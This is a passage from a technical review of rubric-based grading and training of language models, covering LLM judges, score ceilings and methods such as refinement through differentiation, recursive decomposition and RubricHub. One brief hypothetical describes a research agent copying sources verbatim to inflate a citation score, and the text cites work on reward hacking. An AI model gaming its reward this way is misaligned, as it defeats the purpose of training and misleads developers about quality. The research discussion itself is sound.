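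*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) used a more detailed rubric and found large differences in similar behavior. It tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations with people at risk of suicide or self-harm. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it missed at least one criterion for directing the person to help. By weight, the median model met 70.3% of the criteria for directing people to help, and the best model met 86.6%. The models and conversations differ from those of Huang and colleagues, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict. But the *DistressBench* results show how a general criterion about crises could make unequal responses look equally safe.

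DistressBench also checks that its criteria can be met. Clinicians prepared a reference response for every conversation, and the same panel of three judges graded these responses against the same 6,901 criteria.

| Responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians' references | 0.987 |
| Best model | 0.884 |
| Median model | 0.714 |

Impossible criteria therefore can't explain why the best model falls short of full marks. However, the clinicians, unlike the models, could see the rubric when they prepared their references, so Rein and colleagues treat the gap as a rough sign that the criteria can be met rather than as a comparison between models and people.

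A Gemini model had also drafted 659 of the 718 references for the clinicians to revise, and one of the three judges was a Gemini model that might have favored text from a related model. But the references that clinicians wrote from scratch scored slightly higher than the drafted ones (0.995 against 0.986), so favoritism is unlikely to explain the high scores.

Testing more models can serve the same purpose as a reference response. On criteria about safety disclaimers, 22 of the 25 models scored between 5.4% and 10.9%, but one scored 84.6% and two others scored above 35%. The three higher scores suggest that the criteria were reasonable and possible to meet, which would have been unclear from the other 22 models alone.

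This check is most useful when models tie well below the maximum. On avoiding moralizing, the median model scored 98.2% and the best 99.2%, so even a perfect reference could barely score higher. Only comparing the responses could show whether the models are equally good at this or the criteria are too easy.

### What the judge needs from the rubric

Removing parts of a rubric can show which parts help a judge separate responses. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, did this with questions from national exams in Taiwan. Six model configurations wrote answers, and the same six graded them. For twelve questions, Lin had them grade once with the full rubric, once without its criteria and score levels, and once with the official answer removed too.

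| What the judge could see | Reliability | Median spread between answers, relative to the full rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | 100% |
| Official answer only | 0.888 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | 68% |

Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than from the judges. The spread is for the five questions on which answers clearly differed. When judges had the official answer, removing the detailed criteria changed little. Without the official answer, the spread fell little on a mathematics question and a civics question that judges could answer themselves, but it fell to between 30% and 36% on questions they could grade only by checking the official answer.

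Three of the twelve questions were essays with no official answer, so removing the criteria left the judges with only the question. Whatever guidance the judges had, the average scores of the six models' essays stayed within 0.04 of each other on a 0-to-1 scale. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have been unable to recognize better prose, so the result doesn't show that detailed criteria are useless for open-ended tasks. Lin notes that only human graders could tell which explanation is right.

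Low reliability doesn't identify the cause either, because reliability, like KR-20, falls when answers get similar scores. Reliability was only 0.466 on six questions whose sources gave no scoring criteria, four of them essays, compared with about 0.95 on questions with detailed rubrics. Yet the judges disagreed no more than usual about individual answers to those six questions.

Lin also found that more capable judges graded no better. The choice of judge explained 0.2% of the variance in scores, and six stronger configurations gave almost the same scores as the cheaper ones. But the cheaper judges were capable models, so this doesn't contradict the poor results Huang and colleagues got from a much smaller model. The best writer in Lin's study averaged 0.934, which left few chances to test whether a stronger judge is better at separating two very good answers.

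### Can the judge see the difference?

The most reliable way to test a judge is to compare its verdicts with human ones. Zhu recommends recording wrong passes and wrong failures separately for each criterion. Wrong passes create a false ceiling because they give full marks to responses that don't deserve them.

Rein and colleagues had three clinicians grade the same responses for 75 of their conversations. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.73 between the judges and the clinicians and 0.64 among the clinicians. This is good evidence that the panel could apply those criteria, but it can't show whether a judge would notice differences that the criteria leave out.

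A method that takes less work is to test the judge on answers whose correct grade is already known. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, recommends that a judge and its rubric pass such a test before they grade real answers. In the red foot example, a developer could delete the warning signs from answer B and check that the judge now marks the sixth criterion as failed. Lin used an empty answer sheet, which scored zero all 432 times, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 0.990. A judge could grade both of these easy cases correctly and still overlook one missing sentence.

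*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, argues that judges are better at confirming what a text contains than at noticing what it leaves out. It also found that written guidance can make judges more consistent. Two models from the same family barely agreed on how serious an omission was, with a kappa of 0.18. With a written severity scale, two models from different families reached 0.66. Part of that gain came from an easier comparison, but agreement was still 0.50 to 0.56 in the harder version. Poor agreement can therefore result from the instructions rather than the judges.

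Clear instructions don't always fix the problem. *Judging the Judges* (2026) looked at 25,600 responses from training runs that used two judges, GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model. The method discarded about a quarter of the responses because the judges disagreed, and GPT-4o-mini had given the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. In one case, the rubric explicitly required both the name of a hormone and the process it controls. The response named the hormone but gave an incomplete explanation, which the judges penalized to different degrees. A judge as lenient as GPT-4o-mini could make a rubric look saturated even if its criteria were specific enough.

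A judge may also avoid the ends of a scale. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), twelve judges graded essays from a Brazilian exam. On average, they scored the weakest fifth of essays 62 points higher than human graders did and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. If the judges do compress the scale, excellent essays will seem closer to good ones than they are.

But chance can produce the same pattern. Some essays in the top fifth got there because a human grader was unusually generous, so even a perfect judge would score them lower. To allow for this, the study also used essays with two human grades. It sorted them by one grade and compared the judges' scores with the other.

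### Rubrics written for small judges

The judge and the criteria are hard to assess separately because a rubric that works for one judge may be too vague for another. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write rubrics for a fixed judge with only 1.7 billion parameters. The model earned a higher reward the more its rubric increased the judge's preference for the better of two responses.

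After training, the model's criteria were much more concrete. The share that were only short labels fell from 21.9% to 0.3%, and the share that included a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a question about the largest area with a perimeter of 48, for example, the rubric gave the answer, 144, so the judge didn't have to solve the problem. But a small judge probably wouldn't notice if the expected answer were wrong.

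Li, Xin and colleagues then tried the old and new rubrics with a larger judge. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether a judge favors the better response.

| Rubrics | Judge with 1.7 billion parameters | Judge with 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.2% | 39.7% |
| After training | 46.0% | 62.4% |

Better rubrics raised accuracy by about 20 points with either judge, and the larger judge added about 15 points with either set of rubrics. Changing one at a time shows how much each contributes. With judges from other model families, the better rubrics raised accuracy by only 3.4 points (OLMo) or lowered it slightly (Mistral), so some of the new wording probably suited the judge used in training.

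A small judge may force a rubric writer to be more precise than a large one would, because a rubric that only a capable judge can interpret earns little reward when the judge is weak. But when Li, Xin and colleagues trained with judges of different sizes, the smaller ones did not consistently lead to better policies:

| Size of judge (billions of parameters) | Policy's average score on twelve benchmarks |
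|---|---|
| 0.6 | 67.9 |
| 1.7 | 69.3 |
| 4 | 66.5 |
| 8 | 67.1 |
| 14 | 69.0 |

The differences are small and follow no clear pattern. Most of the benchmarks also have checkable answers, so they provide little evidence about open-ended tasks.

Training can sometimes improve a weak judge enough that it doesn't need to be replaced with a larger one. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, accuracy on individual criteria rose from 0.370 for a judge with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.888 for one with 8 billion. After training on example verdicts, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.902.

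### An order for the tests

It makes sense to run the easiest tests first and to change the rubric only after the judge has passed its tests. Several causes can be present at once, so a developer should rescore the responses after each fix.

1. **Look for near-copies.** Compare the wording and meaning of the tied responses, as RACE does. If they are almost identical, read a few pairs to see whether a small difference matters. If none does, collect more varied responses before changing anything else.
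2. **Test the judge on known differences.** Take responses that meet a criterion, remove what it requires, and have the judge grade both versions. If it gives them the same verdict, try a stronger judge with the same wording, then the same judge with more concrete wording. Whichever change works shows what to fix.
3. **Check for room at the top.** If responses tie below full marks, grade a reference response or one from a different model. A higher score shows that better responses are possible under the current rubric. If nothing scores higher, look for criteria that are impossible or unreasonable.
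4. **Ask experts to compare tied pairs.** They should work independently, without seeing the scores or the names of the models, and explain each choice. Two experts choosing at random would agree on at least 15 of 20 pairs only about 2% of the time. If they agree that often and their reasons concern quality, the rubric is too coarse, and those reasons are a good source of new criteria. If they agree only about half the time, the responses may be equally good, and a tie may be the right result.

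## Refining criteria by comparing strong responses and splitting broad ones

Experts would take far too long to compare tied responses for thousands of prompts, so researchers have language models look for the missing criteria. Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced refinement through differentiation, which compares two strong responses and adds the difference to the rubric. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes recursive rubric decomposition, which finds criteria that too many responses meet and splits them into narrower ones.

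### Comparing the two best responses

Zhang and colleagues start with a rubric that GPT-4.1 writes from the prompt alone, and a pool of responses to that prompt. They then repeat three steps:

1. Score every response in the pool with the current rubric.
2. Give the two highest-scoring responses to GPT-4.1, along with the prompt and the rubric.
3. Have GPT-4.1 identify what distinguishes the two responses and return a revised rubric.

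GPT-4.1 may add, rewrite, split or delete criteria. Its instructions say that the current rubric can't separate high-quality responses well enough, and suggest that a response should fail about half the criteria. Each criterion should test one thing and contain all the information needed to check it.

The two answers about the blood clot behind the eyes tied at 18 out of 20. After comparing them, GPT-4.1 added a two-point criterion for stating that urgent imaging is required to confirm the diagnosis. With the revised rubric, the answer that called for imaging scored 25 out of 27 and the other scored 22.

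The two answers differ by three points, two of them for imaging. The third comes from a new criterion about other nerves that the clot can affect. The answer that earned this point doesn't mention those nerves in the version the paper prints, which may be shortened. GPT-4.1 also added three points for avoiding a wrong diagnosis, although the rubric already gave three for the right one, and both answers earned all six.

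The instructions don't tell GPT-4.1 which response is better. If it misjudges the pair, the new criterion will reward the wrong feature, and the method has no later step to catch the mistake.

### Effects on training

Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO, using GPT-4.1-mini to grade its responses. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's responses with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 chose the trained model's response.

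The experiment varied the responses used to refine the rubrics. Weaker pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and strong pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most varied pool had 16 responses per prompt from a group of 16 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. The first four columns of results are win rates in percent, and the last two are scores out of 1 on benchmarks with expert-written criteria.

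| Rubric used for training | General | LMArena | Medicine | Finance | HealthBench | PRBench finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.2 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 0.172 | 0.174 |
| Starting rubric | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 | 0.300 | 0.269 |
| One weaker pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 | 0.291 | 0.269 |
| One strong pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 | 0.316 | 0.284 |
| Four strong pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 | 0.335 | 0.296 |
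| Four strong pairs, varied pool | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 | 0.351 | 0.302 |

In every column, comparing one strong pair of responses worked better than comparing one weaker pair. Training the model to imitate Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses, a much simpler method, gave a win rate of 25.8% in medicine. That was higher than the win rate with the starting rubric but lower than with any rubric refined using strong pairs.

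The evidence for variety is weaker. The varied pool raised win rates by 0.4 to 3.0 points, but a 35% win rate measured on 1,000 test prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The experiment also didn't test four weaker pairs, so it doesn't show how much of the gain from four strong pairs came from extra rounds of revision.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to pick the winners in the final test, so that the same preferences would underlie both. The win rates therefore show how well training with a rubric teaches the policy GPT-4.1's preferences, including any mistaken ones. The benchmark scores are better evidence of quality because experts wrote the benchmarks' criteria. On HealthBench, the best refined rubrics raised the score by 0.05 over the starting ones.

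In longer training runs on medicine and finance, refinement delayed over-optimization but did not prevent it. With rubrics refined on a single pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then fell quickly, as they did with the starting rubrics. With rubrics refined on four strong pairs from the varied pool, the policies kept their gains until late in training, then declined.

Strong responses from other models didn't help an ordinary reward model in the same way. In medicine, a reward model trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses led to a win rate of 22.4%, compared with 26.8% for one trained on Qwen3-8B-Base's own responses. Zhang and colleagues think the reward model learned superficial features of Gemini's writing, which explicit criteria can ignore.

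### Accuracy among strong responses

The method is meant to improve accuracy among the best responses, where errors do the most harm according to Zhang and colleagues' theorem. They tested this on pairs of responses to 1,000 training prompts, with strong pairs from Qwen3-8B and weak pairs from Qwen3-8B-Base. They counted a rubric as correct if the response GPT-4.1 preferred scored higher, and counted ties as errors.

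| Rubric | Accuracy on strong pairs | Accuracy on weak pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rubric | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One weaker pair | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One strong pair | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four strong pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four strong pairs, varied pool | 47.9% | 69.8% |

The starting rubrics were 26 points less accurate on strong pairs than on weak ones, which is consistent with a ceiling effect. Refinement with strong pairs closed about a third of that gap. The varied pool did 1.3 points worse on strong pairs than the narrower one, but this difference is smaller than the standard error of either figure.

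Because ties count as errors, an accuracy below 50% isn't necessarily worse than chance, and the improvement is hard to interpret. If a revised rubric broke ties at random in 18% of pairs and changed nothing else, about half of those pairs would come out right, and accuracy would rise by nine points, as much as it did with four strong pairs. The trained policies' higher HealthBench scores make it unlikely that all the new distinctions were random, but separate figures for ties and wrong rankings would show whether the revised rubric broke ties better than chance.

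### Choosing pairs with a rubric that can't separate them

The method picks the two best responses using the rubric that needs fixing. When many responses tie for the highest score, the choice among them is arbitrary. Suppose ten of the sixteen responses tie at the top, and only two of the ten mention the warning signs for the patient with the red foot. A random pair contains exactly one of those two in 16 of 45 cases, or 36%. In most of the other cases, neither response mentions the warning signs, so comparing them can't reveal that the rubric is missing them.

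Repeating the process helps, because four independent draws would include at least one useful pair 83% of the time, and any new criterion may break the tie and bring different responses to the top. However, a response that is wrongly failed on a criterion, or that fails a minor one, may never rank high enough to be compared. On the five generic criteria, the long version of answer B loses a point for concision, so it would rank below answer A and could be left out of the comparison even though it includes the warning signs.

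*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh et al., 2026) finds gaps in a rubric without relying on the rubric's own ranking of responses. One model writes a response intended to meet every current criterion. A second model, which sees only the prompt and the response, lists what the response still lacks, and the relevant omissions become new criteria. A similar step uses deliberately bad responses to find flaws that the rubric doesn't cover. Together, the two steps raised the average rank correlation with expert-written rubrics from 0.362 to 0.395.

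Comparing stronger pairs of responses also led to somewhat different kinds of revision. In medicine, comparisons of weaker responses accounted for 67% of the revisions that corrected errors in the rubric, while comparisons of strong responses accounted for 56% of the revisions that split a complex criterion into parts. Shen and colleagues built their method around splitting criteria in this way.

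### Splitting criteria that most responses meet

Recursive rubric decomposition starts with eight sample responses to a prompt, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A language model reads the prompt and the samples and proposes a rubric. If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, the model writes two narrower ones. For the patient's question, it might split "The response gives practical help" into one criterion about relieving the redness and another about when to seek urgent care.

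Each new criterion has to pass two filters:

- **Direction.** Shen and colleagues discard a criterion if it favors a response by the small model Llama3-8B over one by GPT-4o.
- **Redundancy.** A language model checks whether the criterion overlaps with an existing one or contradicts it. Overlap includes any case in which an existing criterion already covers at least 70% of the meaning.

The process repeats until the filters have rejected 15 proposals. On JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult response pairs, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 within three rounds.

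The threshold of two out of eight is stricter than necessary to separate the samples. Eight responses make 28 pairs. The method splits a criterion that four responses meet, which separates 16 pairs, the most possible, but keeps one that only a single response meets, which separates 7. The strict threshold makes more sense if the rubric will later grade better responses, since harder criteria leave more room for their scores to differ.

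This method infers from a high pass rate that a criterion is too broad, whereas refinement through differentiation asks the model to explain a difference between two particular responses. The inference can be wrong, since eight good responses may all meet a specific criterion such as "The response names the correct diagnosis."

### The ratio behind the method

Shen and colleagues justify the splitting and filtering with a bound on how often a rubric ranks two responses incorrectly. They treat each criterion as casting a vote for one of the responses. The edge of criterion $k$, written $\mu_k$, is how strongly it favors the better response on average. Its votes also contain noise, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how large the noise is and how often criteria make the same mistakes. With weights $w$, the ratio to maximize is

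$$\Xi=\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma w}$$

$\Xi$ is the square of the total weighted edge divided by the variance of the weighted noise. If every edge is positive and very large errors are rare, the chance of ranking a pair incorrectly is at most $e^{-\Xi/2}$.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria, each with an edge of 0.5 and a noise variance of 1. Two of them are near-duplicates whose noise has a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent of both.

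| Weights | Numerator | Denominator | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal: 1, 1, 1 | 2.25 | 4.80 | 0.47 |
| One duplicate removed: 1, 0, 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Whitened: 0.73, 0.73, 1 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Best possible: 0.53, 0.53, 1 | 1.05 | 2.05 | 0.51 |

Counting both duplicate criteria at full weight is worse than deleting one of them. The duplicate adds to the stronger response's lead, but it adds more to the noise because the two criteria tend to be wrong together.

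The same reasoning limits what a longer rubric can achieve. For $m$ equally weighted criteria with the same edge $\mu$, noise variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the ratio is

$$\Xi=\frac{m\mu^2}{\sigma^2\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right]}$$

If each criterion has an edge of 0.5 and a variance of 1, going from ten independent criteria to twenty doubles the ratio from 2.5 to 5 and lowers the bound on errors from 29% to 8%. If the criteria have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the ratio rises only from 0.45 to 0.48, and the bound stays at about 80%. Splitting a broad criterion therefore helps only if the new criteria measure different things. A criterion with a negative edge pulls the total toward the worse response.

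In practice, the method doesn't maximize this ratio, because finding the edges would require pairs with known winners. It uses "whitened" weights instead, which depend only on the correlations:

$$w\propto\Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The formula transforms the criteria into uncorrelated combinations and gives each the same weight, which reduces the influence of duplicates. In the example, whitening does about as well as deleting one duplicate, but it needs a good estimate of $\Sigma$. Eight responses alone would not be enough for twenty criteria, because the estimated matrix would have no inverse.

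### Accuracy and training results

Shen and colleagues tested the rubrics on 350 JudgeBench pairs and on PPE, a set of about 10,200 human preferences. The table shows accuracy when GPT-4o both wrote the rubrics and judged the responses.

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing eight responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
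| Refinement through differentiation | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| Decomposition, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Decomposition, whitened weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

GPT-4o was much less accurate with a naive rubric, written from the prompt alone, than with no rubric. On JudgeBench, showing the rubric writer sample responses raised accuracy by 24 points, which was most of the recovery. Splitting and filtering the criteria added another three points, and the whitened weights added three more. With only 350 pairs, each figure has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

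PPE provides stronger evidence for splitting and filtering because it is much larger and showed a bigger gain. Using rubrics written with the responses in view was still slightly worse than using no rubric, while decomposition with equal weights was four points better than no rubric. The full method also scored highest on both benchmarks, at 64.8% and 70.9%, when Llama 3.1 405B wrote the rubrics and judged the responses.

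The 17.7-point gain on JudgeBench over GPT-4o without a rubric overstates the contribution of better criteria. The rubric writer had seen four responses by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, while GPT-4o judging alone had not. When all the sample responses came from GPT-4o, accuracy with whitened weights fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. Many JudgeBench questions have a correct answer, which Gemini's responses could reveal. In a published example about the law of evidence, the final criteria state the exception that makes one multiple-choice option correct.

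Shen and colleagues trained models on 4,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The reward for Qwen3-4B rose by about 160% with decomposed rubrics, compared with 10% to 20% with the simpler rubrics and refinement through differentiation. These percentages are not comparable, because each policy was graded on its own rubrics. For example, a policy that starts at 0.30 on a strict rubric can gain 160% by reaching 0.78, while one that starts at 0.85 on an easy rubric can gain at most 18%, even if its responses improve just as much.

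Scores on outside benchmarks allow a fairer comparison:

| Source of reward | BiGGen, Qwen3-4B | BiGGen, Llama 3.1 8B | HealthBench Hard, Qwen3-4B | HealthBench Hard, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.9 | 67.0 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
| Rubric written after seeing responses | 79.2 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 47.2 |
| Refinement through differentiation | 78.6 | 67.3 | 58.7 | 47.5 |
| Decomposition, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
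| Decomposition, whitened weights | 82.8 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 49.3 |

Decomposition with whitened weights gave the best overall score in all four columns, but by much less than the reward curves suggest. Its lead over refinement through differentiation ranges from 1.8 to 4.2 points. For Llama on HealthBench Hard, training on any of these rubrics produced most of the 12-point improvement. The HealthBench Hard scores also can't be compared with official ones. Qwen3-4B scored 55.9 before training, far above the scores OpenAI reported for its latest models, so the grading must have been different.

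### Where the direction filter fails

The direction filter compares a response from a strong model with one from a weak model, but the ceiling effect concerns pairs of strong responses. If GPT-4o and Llama3-8B both meet a criterion, or both fail it, the criterion passes the filter without its direction being tested. Even a criterion that favors GPT-4o over Llama3-8B may favor the worse of two excellent responses. For example, more detail may distinguish a strong model's response from a weak one's but make an already thorough answer too long.

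Shen and colleagues call the filter a "conservative sanity-check". They warn that it can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or an admission of uncertainty, and recommend turning it off or replacing it in such cases. They also acknowledge that repeated splitting can produce criteria based on quirks of the sample responses.

Their published examples show both problems. One user asked for a sales email that was as short as possible. The initial rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on unnecessary technical detail. The final one had 30, including criteria that reward an analogy, a case study, statistics, the steps of the service and the technologies used. An email that met all 30 could hardly be short, and the only criterion that mentions brevity sets no limit.

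In another example, the prompt is a question about how many apples are left, given that there are 10 today and one was eaten yesterday. The final rubric rewards "narrative or imaginative storytelling elements." A rubric for an essay about monkeys has two criteria on how monkeys support biodiversity through their interactions with other species, an overlap the redundancy filter should have caught. For a question about Greek science, an initial criterion instructed the judge not to credit the Greeks with modern ideas such as peer review, but a final criterion rewards explaining how Greek debate shaped peer review.

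Most of these additions reward responses for including more content. That may be a common bias, since *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it examined was for including something.

*Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more relevant test of whether meeting a criterion makes a response better. For each proposed criterion, a model writes the best response it can that meets the current rubric but not the new criterion. It then makes the smallest edit that would satisfy the new criterion, and another model compares the two versions. A reverse test starts with a response that meets the criterion and edits it so that it no longer does. The method keeps the criterion only if the version that meets it wins both comparisons.

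Adding warning signs would improve answer A, so that criterion should be kept. Adding an analogy to a good short email probably wouldn't improve it, so that criterion should be rejected. To check the approach, Yang, Pan and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and had language models pick the better version. The models chose correctly 65% to 91% of the time when they compared responses written to fit each rubric, but only 15% to 72% of the time when they compared the rubrics' wording. The approach still relies on a language model to recognize the better of two strong responses, and a mistake would let a bad criterion through.

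### Tests by other researchers

Results from other groups are mixed. In the test most favorable to decomposition, Tkachenko and colleagues had GPT-5.1 write rubrics by several methods. They used each rubric to rank responses from eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and compared the rankings with those from expert-written rubrics. Decomposition's rank correlation averaged 0.393 across four benchmarks, second to their own method's 0.428.

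This test is useful because several of the responses came from models newer than the rubric writer. Tkachenko and colleagues point out that earlier tests of both decomposition and refinement through differentiation relied mainly on responses from models no stronger than the writer. But the eight models included much weaker ones, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the correlation doesn't show how well the rubrics separate the strongest models. Agreement with experts was also fairly weak, at 0.393.

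In their training experiment on HealthBench prompts, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 4.5% higher when trained with their rubrics than with decomposed ones. Their rubrics improved the model's score by 20.5%, so the decomposed rubrics must have improved it by about 15%.

In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) found no benefit from decomposition on *RubricBench* (2026), a set of 1,147 difficult response pairs with human-written criteria. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and rebuilt the method from the paper's description because no code was available.

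| Rubric | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Written by the judge from the prompt | 59.0% |
| Recursive decomposition | 57.6% |
| Written by people | 83.1% |

Decomposition did no better than having the judge write its own rubric; the 1.4-point difference between them is within the margin of error. The same judge was far more accurate with human-written criteria, so the model-written criteria were the main problem. Decomposition also required 273,232 verdicts on sample responses to build the rubrics, or about 238 per prompt, before the judge graded any benchmark responses.

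Some of the contradictory results may depend on how the judge uses the criteria. In *CriterAlign*, Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which of two programs people preferred. A model judging the programs directly was right 60.4% of the time. Accuracy fell to 53.3% with refinement through differentiation, and to between 51.6% and 55.0% with decomposition, depending on the weights.

In those tests, the judge applied each criterion to one program at a time. When it compared both programs side by side on each criterion, accuracy with decomposition rose from 55.0% to 61.8%. Li, Cvejić and colleagues then split only the criteria on which the two programs tied, which addresses the lack of separation more directly than splitting criteria with high pass rates, but this added just 0.4 points.

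Qian and colleagues tested parts of the decomposition approach separately. Splitting broad topics step by step covered 57.4% of the experts' criteria, compared with 52.2% for a rubric written in one step. When they ran the one-step method as many times as the splitting method called the model, the resulting rubrics covered 56.8% on average. But they didn't pool these rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so would work as well as splitting.

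They also applied the whitened weights to a fixed set of criteria. Compared with importance ratings chosen by a language model, these weights gave accuracy 1.0 point lower with one judge and 0.3 points higher with another. Shen and colleagues found that, with GPT-4o, whitened weights gave accuracy about one point higher than model-chosen ones on both benchmarks.

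## Adding harder criteria before and during training

A developer can also make a rubric harder so that scores have room to rise as the policy improves. Li and colleagues do this once, before training starts, when they build the rubrics for RubricHub. Other methods keep changing the criteria while the policy learns.

### RubricHub's three stages

In the first stage, a language model drafts a rubric from the question, a reference answer and a list of principles. The reference answer ties the criteria to what real answers contain. The principles require each criterion to test one thing that a judge can check in the text.

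In the second stage, several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, draft rubrics for the same question, and a model merges the drafts. It combines two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing, so "code compiles" and "code compiles without warnings" both stay. If two merged criteria have different weights, the merged criterion keeps the higher one.

Li and colleagues call the third stage difficulty evolution. The merged rubric covers what a good answer needs, but excellent and exceptional answers may both satisfy it. Li and colleagues therefore pick two answers that scored highly on the draft rubrics and give them to a model, together with the question and the merged rubric. They tell the model that the existing criteria may be too generic or lenient, and ask it for harder versions. Ideally, only the better answer passes each new criterion. The model must not add any criterion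 that both answers satisfy, and it must avoid vague phrases such as "better flow".

In the instructions' example, the generic check "Answer is correct" becomes the strict check "Answer correctly handles exception X and provides mathematical proof Y". For the patient with the red foot, "The response refers the patient to a doctor" might become "The response tells the patient to seek urgent care if the foot turns cold, pale or blue". Answers A and B both meet the first version, but only B meets the second.

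The third stage adds the strict criteria to the merged rubric and keeps all the old ones. If every response meets 25 old criteria and the stage adds five of equal weight, no response can score below 25/30, or 0.83. This narrows the range of scores, but GRPO corrects for that by dividing by the standard deviation. Keeping the old criteria also means that a response that fails one of them still loses points.

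Difficulty evolution shares a weakness with refinement through differentiation. It chooses the two answers by their scores on rubrics that may not separate strong answers well, and the model's instructions don't specify which answer is better.

The finished dataset has about 110,000 questions. Medicine and science make up 27% each, and the rest covers instruction following, writing and general chat. Medical and writing questions average more than 30 criteria each. Qwen3-235B, a strong open model when the dataset came out, scores only about 0.6 on average, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the rubrics leave models room to improve. A low average alone doesn't show that the rubrics distinguish between strong answers.

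Another of their experiments gives better evidence. They sampled answers to each training question and kept the one with the highest rubric score. The average score was 63.5 out of 100 with one answer per question and 79.5 with the best of twelve, so answers to the same question must often get quite different scores. Choosing the highest score also favors answers that the judge overrated by chance. But a model trained to imitate the best of twelve scored 48.8 on HealthBench, against 43.6 for one trained on single answers, so the score differences partly reflected quality.

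### How much the hardening step contributes

To measure the effect of each stage, Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on rubrics from successive versions of the method. LLMEval-Med is a second medical benchmark.

| Rubrics used for training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.8 | 50.3 |
| Written directly by one model | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| With a reference answer and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
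| With several models' drafts merged | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With harder criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

The harder criteria added 1.2 points on HealthBench, or 23% of the 5.3-point gain over the simplest rubrics. The other 77% came from the reference answer, the principles and the merging. On LLMEval-Med, the harder criteria accounted for half of the 7.8-point gain. Both gains are small compared with the effect of training on any rubric, since even the simplest rubrics raised HealthBench scores by 38 points.

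The LLMEval-Med result is also uncertain, because Li and colleagues report 75.3 elsewhere in the paper for what appears to be the same training run. If that figure is correct, the harder criteria made no difference on this benchmark or slightly lowered the score. The experiment also did not include a comparison with rubrics that gained the same number of ordinary criteria, so some of the benefit may come from the rubrics being longer.

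The method as a whole has stronger support. When Li and colleagues wrote new rubrics for the same medical questions that Gunjal and colleagues had used, the HealthBench score rose from 47.7 to 62.1.

### Why training overtakes a fixed rubric

Hardening a rubric before training relies on answers from existing models. The policy's answers then change during training, and some of their flaws appear only after the policy has learned to increase its reward. For example, a research agent might start copying passages word for word from its sources to raise its score for accurate citations. Someone who had read only ordinary answers would probably not think to write a criterion against that. Starting with a much harder rubric doesn't solve the problem either, because the policy can't learn from criteria that every early response fails.

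Tian and colleagues, whose method RARE trains a small model to write video scripts, tested whether changing the rubric helps. They stopped training just before the first revision of a rubric shared by all requests, then trained two copies of the policy from that point, one with the original rubric and one with the revised rubric. Both copies saw the same requests in the same order. The revised-rubric copy led by 0.12 points out of 100 after five steps and by 0.79 after twenty. The gain is small and comes from one pair of runs for each of three video types, but the rubric was the only planned difference between the copies.

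Four other methods change criteria as they go. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent that searches the web and writes long answers with citations. EvoRubrics, by Ding and colleagues, trains a rubric writer alongside the policy. RACE, by Chen, Jiang and colleagues, switches between training the policy and training the rubric writer. In *When the Critic Falls Behind*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) introduced RuHarness, which uses criteria to improve the software around an agent.

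| Method | What triggers a change | What changes | Who writes the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
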